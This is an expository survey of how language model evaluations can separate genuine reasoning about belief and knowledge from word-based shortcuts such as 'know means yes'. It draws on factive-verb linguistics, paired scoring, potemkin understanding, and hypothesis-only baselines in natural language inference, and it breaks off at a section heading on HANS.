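# Telling Epistemic Competence from Lexical Heuristics in Language Model Evaluations

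## Belief, knowledge and the verbs that report them

Language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers test them for epistemic competence, among other abilities. This is the ability to answer correctly about who believes or knows what, and what is true, even when the wording changes but the meaning does not. A model that scores well may have this ability, or it may have learned a much simpler rule, such as answering "yes, that is true" whenever the word "know" appears. Both give the same answer on many test items, so researchers cannot tell from the score alone which one the model has learned. The two are hard to separate partly because the choice between "know" and "think" in English carries a good deal of information about truth, which a competent reader also uses.

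### Factive and non-factive verbs

Linguists call verbs such as "believe", "know", "think" and "doubt" attitude verbs. They relate a person to a claim, which is called the embedded claim. In "James thinks that it is raining", the embedded claim is that it is raining. Someone who says this sentence commits herself to a claim about what James thinks, but not about the weather, so she can add "but it's dry outside" without contradicting herself. After "James knows that it is raining", the same addition sounds like a contradiction.

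In 1970 the linguists Paul and Carol Kiparsky called verbs like "know" factive; "think" and "believe" are non-factive. Their test for the difference, which Degen and Tonhauser describe in detail in *Are there factive predicates?*, is to negate a sentence or turn it into a question and see whether it still suggests that the clause after the verb is true. "James doesn't know that it is raining" and "Does James know that it is raining?" both still suggest that it is raining. Replacing "know" with "think" removes the suggestion from both. Something that a sentence takes for granted in this way is a presupposition, and its survival under negation or in a question is projection.

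Unlike presuppositions, a sentence's ordinary consequences do not survive negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts", which implies both that there is a knave and that he did something illegal. The negated sentence still implies that there is a knave, but not that he did anything illegal. Similarly, "James does not know that it is raining" still implies that it is raining, but no longer implies that James believes it. A reader can therefore learn about the weather from a sentence that only denies something about James.

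Many later linguists call a verb factive only if, in addition to projection, the affirmative sentence entails the embedded claim, meaning that the sentence cannot be true unless the claim is. "Joan made clear that the groom is unreliable" passes the Kiparskys' test, but as Degen and Tonhauser point out, a speaker can add that Joan was wrong, because the groom is very reliable. On the usual view, "know" meets both requirements. Hazlett defended a minority view in his 2010 paper "The Myth of Factive Verbs", which he looks back on in *Factive Presupposition and the Truth Condition on Knowledge*. On that account, "S knows p" can be true when p is not, and the usual implication of truth comes from the way people converse. His best-known example is that everyone knew that stress caused ulcers, until two Australian doctors proved in the early 1980s that the cause was a bacterial infection. Defenders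 of the usual view answer that "knew" here reports only a firm belief, or a feeling of knowing. The dispute matters less for testing a reader than it seems, since both sides agree that stress did not cause the ulcers, and a reader who relied on "knew" alone would get this wrong.

Projection, too, is a default that context can override. In 2008 the American general Dan McNeill told reporters "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive", and added that he did not know whether he was dead either. Nobody would conclude that McNeill took Omar to be alive. But "Vader didn't know that Luke was alive" conveys that Luke was alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an explanation that goes back to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. If it had been common ground that Omar was alive, McNeill would have known it and his sentence would have been false, so the hearer infers that McNeill is not taking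 it for granted. The Vader sentence creates no such conflict, because the speaker can know something Vader did not.

Degen and Tonhauser asked people to imagine overhearing a question at a party, such as "Did Sandra discover that Julian dances salsa?", and to rate on a slider from 0 to 1 whether the speaker was certain that Julian dances salsa. They tested 20 verbs and verb phrases and analysed answers from 266 people. "Know" and "be annoyed" got the highest ratings, and "pretend", "be right" and "think" got the lowest. No gap in the ratings separated factive verbs from the rest. "Acknowledge", "hear" and "inform", which linguists class as only optionally factive, scored at least as high as the supposedly factive "reveal" or "discover". When 436 people had to answer yes or no instead, the verbs fell in almost the same order. The contrast between "know" and "think" is therefore large and dependable,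 but a test built on a long list of "factive" verbs would be less reliable.

Even with "know", readers consider how plausible the claim is as well as which verb reports it. In *Projection without lexically-specified presupposition*, Scontras and Tonhauser gave 873 people a short story that ended in a sentence such as "Cole doesn't know that Charley speaks Spanish", and asked how likely it was that Charley speaks Spanish. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings were 0.35 higher after "doesn't know" than after "doesn't think". For the two negated sentences taken together, ratings were also 0.16 higher when the story made the claim more plausible, for instance by placing Charley in Mexico instead of Korea.

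### Why "thinks" hints at error

"Thinks" and "believes" often suggest some doubt about the belief they report, although "James thinks that it is raining" does not entail that it is dry. In *Neg-raising believe and Maximize Presupposition*, Alxatib and Ðurović consider a conversation in which both parties already accept that Tesla designed the Tesla coil. Saying "Kim believes that Tesla designed the Tesla coil" is odd in that conversation because it seems to suggest that Tesla didn't.

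The standard explanation is that "believes" competes with "knows". The speaker could have said "Kim knows that Tesla designed the Tesla coil", which reports the same belief and also presupposes that it is true. According to a principle called Maximize Presupposition, when two sentences otherwise convey the same information in the context, a speaker should use the one that presupposes more, provided that the presupposition holds. Someone who hears "believes" therefore looks for a reason the speaker didn't use "knows". Linguists call the resulting inference an anti-presupposition.

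Taken strictly, this reasoning shows only that the speaker does not regard the claim as something both parties already accept. She might have many reasons for that, including that she believes it and thinks the hearer doesn't. In 2008 the linguist Emmanuel Chemla proposed an extra step, which Rouillard and Schwarz reconstruct in *Presuppositional implicatures*. A speaker can properly use "knows" if she believes the embedded claim and expects the hearer to take her word for it. If she avoids "knows", one of these conditions must fail. A hearer who assumes that she does expect to be taken at her word can therefore conclude that she does not believe the claim.

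Rouillard and Schwarz compare two sentences that illustrate the step and its limits. A hearer of "John believes that I have a sister" gathers that the speaker has no sister, since people generally know such things about themselves. A hearer of "John believes that Mary has a sister" can conclude little about Mary's family, because the speaker may not know whether she has a sister. The verb is the same in both, so the difference comes from whether the speaker could be expected to know. Rouillard and Schwarz think that Chemla's condition is too strong and that the speaker's reliability on the matter is what counts, but the contrast holds on either view.

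The negated sentence "Kim does not believe that Tesla designed the Tesla coil" is quite natural among people who accept that he did. Alxatib and Ðurović say this is because English speakers usually understand "does not believe that p" as "believes that not p". That is more than "does not know that p" conveys, so the two sentences no longer compete. Plausibility also affects whether readers accept a reported belief. *The negatively biased Mandarin belief verb yǐwéi* (2019) contrasts a parent's remark that her daughter thinks she's a mermaid with a report that investigators think a motorcyclist hit something in the road. Readers reject the first belief and tend to accept the second. Mandarin has a neutral verb for "think" and a separate verb, yǐwéi, for beliefs that the speaker regards as wrong or doubtful. In false-belief tasks, a character in a story misses a change and so holds an outdated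 belief. Children do better at these tasks when the experimenter uses yǐwéi.

English "thinks" has a weaker effect of the same sort, and it appears in language models too. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) compared 41 models with human readers on stories in which someone moves an object. People, and the models on average, leaned more towards the object's old location when the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". The size of the human effect fell in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that a model could learn this effect from word statistics, if "X thinks p" often occurs in texts where p is uncertain or false. If so, a humanlike response to "thinks" is poor evidence that the model has reasoned about what the speaker could have said instead.

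### Is it true, does he believe it, does he know it?

Any report about James and the rain raises three questions: whether it is raining, whether James believes it is raining, and whether he knows it is raining. Scontras and Tonhauser use four possible situations to separate these questions. They treat knowledge as true belief, which is enough here, though many philosophers would also require something more, such as good reasons.

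| Situation | Is it raining? | Does James believe it? | Does James know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining and James believes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is dry and James believes it is raining | No | Yes | No |
| It is raining and James does not believe it | Yes | No | No |
| It is dry and James does not believe it is raining | No | No | No |

"James knows that it is raining" fits only the situation in which it is raining and James believes it is. "James thinks that it is raining" fits whenever he has that belief, whether or not it is raining. Read literally, "James doesn't know that it is raining" excludes only the first situation, but readers tend to assume that it is raining and James is unaware of it.

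Scontras and Tonhauser explain this without making a presupposition part of the meaning of "know". Suppose the topic is what James believes, and the speaker assumes nothing about the weather. "James doesn't think that it is raining" would then be more informative than "James doesn't know that it is raining", because it rules out his believing that it is raining whatever the weather, while "doesn't know" rules this out only if it is raining. If the speaker already assumes that it is raining, "doesn't know" conveys what James believes just as well. So a hearer who is told "doesn't know" has some reason to infer that the speaker assumes it is raining.

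Tests of language models often follow the same statement of belief with a question about either truth or belief. The answer to the verification question "I believe that p. Is it true that p?" depends on the facts about p, while the answer to the belief confirmation question "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" is yes regardless of those facts. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds in KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions written to test models on belief and knowledge.

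Confusing belief with knowledge causes practical problems. Suzgun and colleagues give the example of a patient who tells a doctor "I believe I have cancer". If she is mistaken, a system summarising the visit would endorse her false belief by writing that she has cancer, but if it omitted the belief because her scan was clear, it would leave out something the doctor needs to know. Similarly, a courtroom record has to distinguish what a witness believes from what she knows, and a counsellor can do little for a client whose false belief is missing from the notes.

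### Lexical heuristics and shortcuts

A lexical heuristic is a rule that picks an answer from the presence of particular words, such as "know" or "think", without working out what the whole text says. It is one kind of shortcut, which is any rule that works on a given test but fails where the intended ability would succeed. A model that always named the last place mentioned in a story would also be using a shortcut, though one that has nothing to do with attitude verbs.

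Take the rule "know means yes", and ask whether it is raining after each of these sentences:

- James knows that it is raining.
- James can't know that it is raining, because the sky is clear.

The rule gives "yes" for both reports, but someone who has understood the sentences answers "yes" to the plain report and "no" to the one about the clear sky. If a test contains only plain reports, the rule gets a perfect score. The companion rule, "think means no", gives the right answer for the mermaid sentence but the wrong one for "James thinks that it is raining, and he's right".

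Responding to the verb is not always a shortcut, though. Rumfitt (1998) notes in *Presupposition* that someone who accepts or denies that Fred knows that the earth moves may legitimately be presumed to accept that it moves, so a reader who ignored "know" would be ignoring evidence. Suzgun and colleagues found that models recognised true statements more often when "I know that" stood in front of them, and suspected that the models rely too much on surface patterns. They may be right, but a reader who fully understood "know" would also find the words helpful, so the gain alone fits either explanation. A more informative test is how the verb's influence changes with the rest of the text, for example when someone denies the embedded claim outright or when the speaker is in no position to know.

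A test also should not expect more certainty from a model than people have. In Degen and Tonhauser's party experiment, the average rating for "discover" was 0.78. If the test counts only "yes, the speaker is certain" as correct, a model can lose marks for uncertainty that human readers share.

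## Theory: when a correct answer shows understanding

A correct answer is evidence of epistemic competence only if a model without that competence would probably have answered differently. To compare competence with a particular lexical heuristic, a researcher can divide the probability of the observed answer under competence by its probability under the heuristic. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying the earlier odds of competence over the heuristic by this ratio gives the updated odds. If both explanations make the answer equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, however many such items the test has.

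### Eight items and three rules

Suppose that B is an invented object, so that a reader can learn its colour only from the text, and that the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "can't tell". Three simple rules can take the same test as a competent reader:

- Always yes: answer "yes" to everything.
- Verb rule: answer "yes" if the statement about James contains "know", and "can't tell" if it contains "think".
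- Colour rule: report whether B is red, whatever the question is.

Italics mark the wrong answers.

| Item | Text | Question | Right answer | Always yes | Verb rule | Colour rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | James knows B is red. | Is it red? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | James thinks B is red. | Is it red? | Can't tell | *Yes* | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| 3 | James doesn't know that B is red. | Is it red? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
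| 4 | James doesn't think B is red. | Is it red? | Can't tell | *Yes* | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| 5 | James thinks B is red. | Does he think so? | Yes | Yes | *Can't tell* | *Can't tell* |
| 6 | James knows B is red. | Does he think so? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | James thinks B is red, but it is blue. | Is it red? | No | *Yes* | *Can't tell* | No |
| 8 | James thinks B is red, but it is blue. | Does he think it is red? | Yes | Yes | *Can't tell* | *No* |
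| Score | | | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The colour rule does best, although it treats a question about James as a question about B. A model needs to understand much of the text to follow the rule, so the rule is not a lexical heuristic. It is still a shortcut, and a test with few questions about belief would hardly penalise it.

All three rules get items 1, 3 and 6 right, so these items do not distinguish any of them from competence. Only "always yes" gets items 2 and 4 wrong, and only the verb and colour rules get item 5 wrong. Items 7 and 8 together are enough to distinguish all three rules from competence.

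Suppose a competent model gives the right answer 95% of the time and each wrong answer 2.5% of the time, and a model that uses the verb rule gives the rule's answer 95% of the time and each other answer 2.5% of the time. Then "no" on item 7 is 38 times as likely from the competent model as from the one using the verb rule, while "yes" on item 1 is equally likely from both. Repeating item 7 with new names and colours multiplies this ratio by less than 38 each time, because a model usually answers all versions the same way. Repeating the item can't distinguish competence from the colour rule, because that rule also gives "no".

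These calculations assume that the gold answers are correct. Item 3's is the doubtful one, because "yes" relies on projection, which context can override. A strictly literal reader would answer "can't tell" and be marked wrong. Researchers therefore have to check the answer key of such a test, including KaBLE's, before blaming a model for departing from it.

A total score can also mix several abilities, as the colour rule's 6 out of 8 does. *BenchMIRT*, a statistical method that the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, looks for such mixtures in 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It estimates each question's difficulty and how well the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. One benchmark of social bias, usually grouped with safety tests, turned out to track general reasoning much more closely than safety. But the method relies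 on differences between models, so if every model used the colour rule, it could not detect from their answers that another ability was missing.

### Credit for both questions

A simple remedy is to give credit for a statement only when the model correctly answers both the question about B and the question about James. Three statements in the example come with both questions, in items 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 7 and 8. Each rule then earns credit for only one of the three statements, and it is the same one for every rule, "James knows B is red", where both answers are "yes". Random guessing among the three possible answers would earn credit for a third of the single items but only a ninth of the pairs.

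Paired scoring also lowers the score of a competent model that makes occasional mistakes. If a model gets 90% of each kind of question right and its errors are independent, it gets both questions right in 81% of pairs. A fall from 90% to 81% is therefore not a sign of a shortcut. Reporting the scores for each kind of question separately also helps. On the three paired statements, the colour rule gets all three questions about B right but only one of the three about James, so the separate scores are enough to show where it fails.

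Even a perfect paired score doesn't exclude every rule. Suppose a model answers "yes" to every question about what James thinks. For other questions, it answers "no" if the text contains "but" and otherwise follows the verb rule. It gets all eight items and all three pairs right. It would fail on "James doesn't think B is red. Does he think so?" and on "James thinks B is red, but Ann isn't sure. Is it red?" Researchers can add both items, but only after someone has thought of the rule. The same limit applies to challenge sets such as HANS, which targets shortcuts in natural language inference.

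### Why a short exam works for people

Teachers have the same problem, but they trust short exams. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why this is reasonable for people and may not be for models. They argue that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. A student who believes that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs only one or two questions to find the mistake.

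In their formal version, X is the set of all strings that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it. An interpretation is a function f from X to {0, 1}, which gives 1 to the strings that count as valid. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that language models can have. A keystone is a minimal set of strings S such that, for every f in F_h,

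if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who gets the whole keystone right must therefore have the correct interpretation. The same holds for a model if F_l = F_h or, more weakly, if every model misreading is one that people also have. Mancoridis and colleagues call it potemkin understanding, after the façades of Potemkin villages, when a model gets the keystone right but still has the wrong interpretation.

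"James thinks B is red. Is it red?" might serve as part of a keystone for adult English speakers. Someone who answers "can't tell" has evidently seen that the sentence is about James's opinion, and we would expect her to know what that opinion is. The verb rule also produces "can't tell", but it fails on "Does he think so?" No ordinary speaker would give that combination of answers, so an exam written for people doesn't need the second question. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) had already warned that tests suited to people may not suit machines, after the model BERT came close to human performance on a benchmark of arguments in ordinary language.

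Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The keystone was a correct definition, which the models gave 94.2% of the time. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined by classifying examples (such as whether two words form a slant rhyme), generating new examples under constraints, and editing existing ones (such as filling in the missing part of a haiku).

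The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. It averaged 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is doubled so that 1 corresponds to guessing between two answers. Models therefore misclassified about 28% of the examples. They varied most on generation, from 0.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.62 for Qwen2-VL. When models had to classify some examples correctly as well as define the concept before being credited with it, their later answers were only modestly better.

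They also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to say which it was. Models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall, with GPT-4o doing so in about 32% and o3-mini in under 2%. A model with a mistaken but stable definition would classify its own examples consistently, so these contradictions suggest that the models were not simply applying a single wrong rule.

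In another procedure, after a model answered a benchmark question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also deliberately wrote slightly wrong answers and graded those. The grades differed from the expected grades about 31% of the time, or 0.62 on the doubled scale. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate, because a model can also approve a wrong answer without noticing the error. But the true rate could be lower if some mismatches come from careless slips in answering or grading rather than from misunderstanding.

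The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that people who can define a concept can also apply it. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, and that the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people fail. The critic also halves all the published rates, which is correct for classification but not for generation and editing, where the rates are already error rates. Even after halving them, the critic doubts that people would do so badly. The objection does not undermine the general point about models, because if a correct definition is poor evidence of understanding in people, it is no better as evidence in models.

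*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the idea to newer models and to coloured-grid puzzles. In the original puzzles, a solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. The paper also asked models to write the rule as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, create an example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from output to input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the original puzzles, and two other models solved 63% and 73%. When a puzzle counted only if a model succeeded at all five further tasks, the five models scored 21–58%.

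Much of such a fall can come from multiplying probabilities. A model that succeeded 90% of the time at each of five tasks, independently, would complete all five for only 59% of puzzles. Beger and colleagues therefore report the product of the five separate accuracies next to the joint score, and anyone who uses paired scoring could do the same. The puzzles for which a model completes all five tasks also vary between runs. GPT-5.4 passed 185 of 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. Even when models had written their rule correctly as a program, they often contradicted it in the other tasks, which is better evidence of patchy understanding.

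### Words that give away the answer

The verb rule does well on the eight items because "know" appears only in items whose answer is "yes". In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that a test of language understanding should contain no such cues. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature of the input, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the answer. With two possible answers, the probability of each should be 0.5 given any one word. A film review that contains "amazing" is more likely to be positive, and a company that sorts reviews would be right to use that fact. But a reader who understands the review also handles negation and sarcasm, and a test cannot show whether a model does so if the word "amazing" is enough to answer correctly.

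Gardner and colleagues model how people introduce such giveaways when they write test items. Imagine a writer who starts from a balanced supply of examples but, whenever a certain word appears with a negative answer, throws the example away with probability r and draws another. Of the examples containing the word, every positive one survives and a fraction 1 − r of the negative ones does, so the share of positive answers is

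p = 1 / (2 − r).

This is 0.5 when r = 0 and two thirds when r = 0.5, and the word becomes a perfect predictor as r approaches 1. The formula does not depend on the size of the collection, so collecting more data in the same way does not change the bias.

More data does make the bias easier to detect. If a word occurs in n items and a share p̂ of them have a given answer, the test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

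where p₀ is the share expected without bias. Take a word that goes with "yes" in 60% of its items when p₀ is 0.5. If it occurs 100 times, z is 2, which could be chance when a researcher checks thousands of words. If it occurs 10,000 times, z is 20. Common words with a slight lean can therefore be stronger evidence of bias than rare words with an extreme one.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, with p₀ set to one third because there are three answers. Even after correcting for the 28,000 words in the vocabulary, they found many more biased words than earlier studies had, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near". To see whether a trained model had learned these associations, they gave it single words instead of sentences. The 50 words most strongly tied to "contradiction" raised the probability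 of that answer by 12.5 percentage points more than 50 weakly tied words did. The difference was 14.7 points for "entailment" and 7.9 for "neutral". Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural. The model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

They also showed that, under strong assumptions of independence, small edits to existing items remove the bias when they change the right answer about half the time. Edits to a set of yes-or-no reading questions came close, with a median of 43% across words, and most words in the edited questions no longer predicted the answer. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the answer, and the edited reviews had about as many words that predicted the answer as the originals.

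The half-the-time guideline is not enough for attitude verbs. Replacing "thinks" with "knows" in items 2 and 5 changes the answer to "Is it red?" but not the answer to "Does he think so?", so it meets the guideline exactly. But "knows" still appears with "yes" in both edited items. Gardner and colleagues warn that their independence assumptions do not hold for real language and advise measuring the words in the edited data directly. A test needs sentences such as "James can't know that B is red, because it is blue" to break the link between "know" and "yes".

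Gardner and colleagues' definition is sound advice for building a test, though it would be too strong as a description of how people read, since competent readers do treat "know" as evidence. Even when single words are balanced, a model can still exploit a combination, such as "thinks" in the statement together with "Is it" in the question. They accept that deciding which features to call simple is somewhat arbitrary.

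### When the task causes the failure

A wrong answer can also mislead. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge or capacity someone has, from performance, what they do with it on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the same caution to machines.

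Babies know that unsupported objects fall, but they drop their toys anyway because their hands are clumsy. Psychologists can detect this knowledge by showing them an object floating without support, which babies stare at for longer, as if surprised. Firestone compares this with the case of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers tried to teach Nim sign language instead, but he still failed to learn its grammar. Because signing doesn't require a vocal tract, his failure made it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn grammar.

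Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or choosing different materials for each. For example, image classifiers confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which is less strange given that they must choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the machine more often than chance. By contrast, nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone found no difference in the conditions that would explain this failure, so he takes it to be real.

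Language models face obstacles of the same kind. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe an experiment on grammar by Hu and Frank. Comparing the probabilities a model assigned to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" often gave better results than asking the model which sentence was better. Answering a question about grammar is an extra demand, and a model can fail at it while still following the grammar itself. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model, which has not been further trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer a question about a false-belief story in the required format but still assign the higher probability to the correct ending.

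A model might answer item 2 of the eight with "James may be right, but nothing here settles it". A program that accepts only "can't tell" would mark this wrong. Evaluators can address this by keeping the items and varying the format, for example by comparing the probabilities of the three answers. If the errors disappear, they came from the format. If the model answers "no" to item 8 in every format, a missing ability becomes the better explanation.

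Defenders of a model could explain away every failure this way. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about letter puzzles, in which models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a rearranged one. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the rearranged version requires counting positions, which models do badly. Whether counting is an extra demand or part of the ability depends on how researchers define the ability, and they should settle the definition before they see the results. In a test of epistemic competence, following an instruction to answer in one word is clearly an extra demand, while noticing the phrase "but it is blue" is part of the competence being tested.

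Millière and Rathkopf raise the possibility that a model has both competence and a heuristic. Small networks trained on a kind of arithmetic can develop a general method while retaining memorised answers that interfere with it. A language model might likewise have both a good procedure for tracking beliefs and a tendency to answer "yes" after "know". It would then fail some items despite having the procedure, and researchers could not tell this from its score.

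### Matching answers and matching computations

Researchers disagree about what models can do partly because they mean two different things by "having" an ability. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) makes this point about theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. People observe an action and infer a mental state from it by some computation. A researcher may ask whether a model infers the same mental state as people do, or whether it uses the same computation. Hu and colleagues find that most claims that models have theory of mind rest on matching answers, while most claims that they lack it rest on altered stories meant to show that the computation differs. Both claims can be correct, because a model can match people's answers while using a different computation.

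Hu and colleagues compare a person who multiplies with a machine that looks up products in a stored table. Both can give the same answers. Whenever the machine fails, its makers can add the missing product, which raises its score without changing its method. Hu and colleagues warn that companies may do something similar when they update a model on published test items, and they recommend testing models that stay fixed and, ideally, are open to inspection. They also imagine a robot instructed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows self-recognition by touching a mark on its own forehead. No one would conclude that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children.

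Hu and colleagues prefer to compare computations, and they suggest tests that keep the principle but change the situation. Millière and Rathkopf agree that a table of stored sums is not competence at addition, but they argue that a machine can add if it has a general method that works on new numbers. They reject the view that it must add as people do, which they call mechanistic chauvinism.

Their position is the better one for epistemic competence, which depends on whether answers stay correct when the wording changes. Whether a model works as people do is still relevant as evidence. If it did, it would probably make the same mistakes, and a short exam designed around those mistakes would be enough. A model that works differently may be just as competent, but researchers need a wider range of items to find out. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) recommends asking people to explain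 a principle, deal with a counterfactual or take on an especially hard case, because someone can get a perfect exam score without understanding. For models, the potemkin results suggest giving less weight to the explanation and more to the new cases.

People may not have a single general method either. Psychologists have found that readers often settle for a "good-enough" interpretation when a sentence strains their memory. *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (2024) treats it as an open question how closely the heuristics of language models resemble these human ones. Hu and colleagues mention theories on which people attribute some mental states directly from what they see, without reasoning through a theory of the mind. They also note that people, too, sometimes multiply from a memorised table. If human understanding is a large collection of heuristics, showing that a model uses heuristics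 does not show that it lacks understanding.

This reply works against anyone who counts every heuristic as a failure, but it does not justify the verb rule, which cannot infer from "James thinks B is red" that James thinks B is red. A model could keep adding exceptions to that rule, such as for "but", negation, and sentences about Ann. If the resulting rules gave correct answers across every change of wording that preserved the meaning, they would be epistemic competence by definition, regardless of how they worked. The practical question is then how wide a range of cases a model's rules handle correctly, compared with a person's.

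That comparison is fair only if people take the same test. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how researchers can do this by excusing human errors as slips while counting a model's errors as proof of incompetence. Millière and Rathkopf report a case in which people had received training and feedback on difficult nested sentences but the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. On the eight items, some adults would surely answer "can't tell" to item 3, or "probably not" to item 2 because "thinks" can suggest that a belief is wrong. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring how often people give such answers instead of assuming that they answer every item correctly.

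## Partial-input baselines and challenge sets in natural language inference

Much of what researchers know about shortcuts in language tests comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). In SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, the premises are photo captions. Online crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. MultiNLI used the same procedure with fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other kinds of text. By early 2018 the best models got more than 85% of SNLI right, and some researchers thought that solving NLI perfectly would require human-level understanding of language.

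### Answering without the premise

If the answer depends on how the premise and hypothesis are related, a model given only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always gives the most common answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* with a simple classifier that used single words and pairs of neighbouring words from the hypothesis. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On MultiNLI it scored between 52% and 54%, compared with about 35%. Such a model is called a partial-input baseline, and it measures how much of a test a model can answer without information that a competent reader would need.

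Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, gave a small neural network only the hypotheses from ten NLI datasets. It did better than always choosing the most common answer on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. On one dataset, converted automatically from annotations for another task, it scored 86.6%, while the best published model, which used both sentences, had scored 80.6%.

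Many of the labels could be predicted from a single word in the hypothesis. In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, "nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 88% of the uses of "sleeping" were in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues found that "outdoors" and "animal" were associated with entailment and "tall" with neutral.

Workers probably used these words because they wanted to finish quickly. An easy way to contradict a caption about someone doing something is to write that the person is asleep. Many of the photos showed dogs, which may be why "cat" was common in contradictions. For an entailed hypothesis, a worker could replace "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some", and for a neutral one, add a reason or a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", with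 "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral one.

To find out whether ordinary models used these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into those that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and 87.6% and 64.1% on MultiNLI. The models evidently benefited from the cues, but they were almost certainly using the premise as well, since the hard scores are about twice what guessing would give. Some of the gap may also arise because items without a familiar cue are harder for other reasons.

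Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem, because it can create new cues. If researchers remove every contradicting hypothesis that contains "no", the word then appears only in entailed and neutral hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels.

A high hypothesis-only score isn't always a sign of a flaw. In the dataset where Poliak and colleagues' network did best, it correctly accepted a hypothesis that began "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are could do the same. A small gap between the partial-input and full-input scores can also be misleading. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, a dataset built in three rounds by writers who tried to fool strong models. In the second round, RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 43.3% with both sentences and 42.6% with the hypothesis alone. The items were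 so hard that seeing the premise barely helped. Researchers therefore need to compare the partial-input score with chance as well as with the full-input score.

Language models leave similar cues when they write the items. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses correctly labeled 72% of SNLI and 88% of a set written by GPT-4. Questions about belief and knowledge written by a language model will probably have the same problem.

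A partial-input baseline can detect cues only in the part of the item it is given. In a test of epistemic competence, the attitude verb is usually in the premise, so a hypothesis-only baseline would miss the rule "know means yes". A baseline given only the verb would be better for detecting that rule. On the previous section's eight items about the object B, it could get at least five right, as the verb rule did.

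### HANS and the overlap rules

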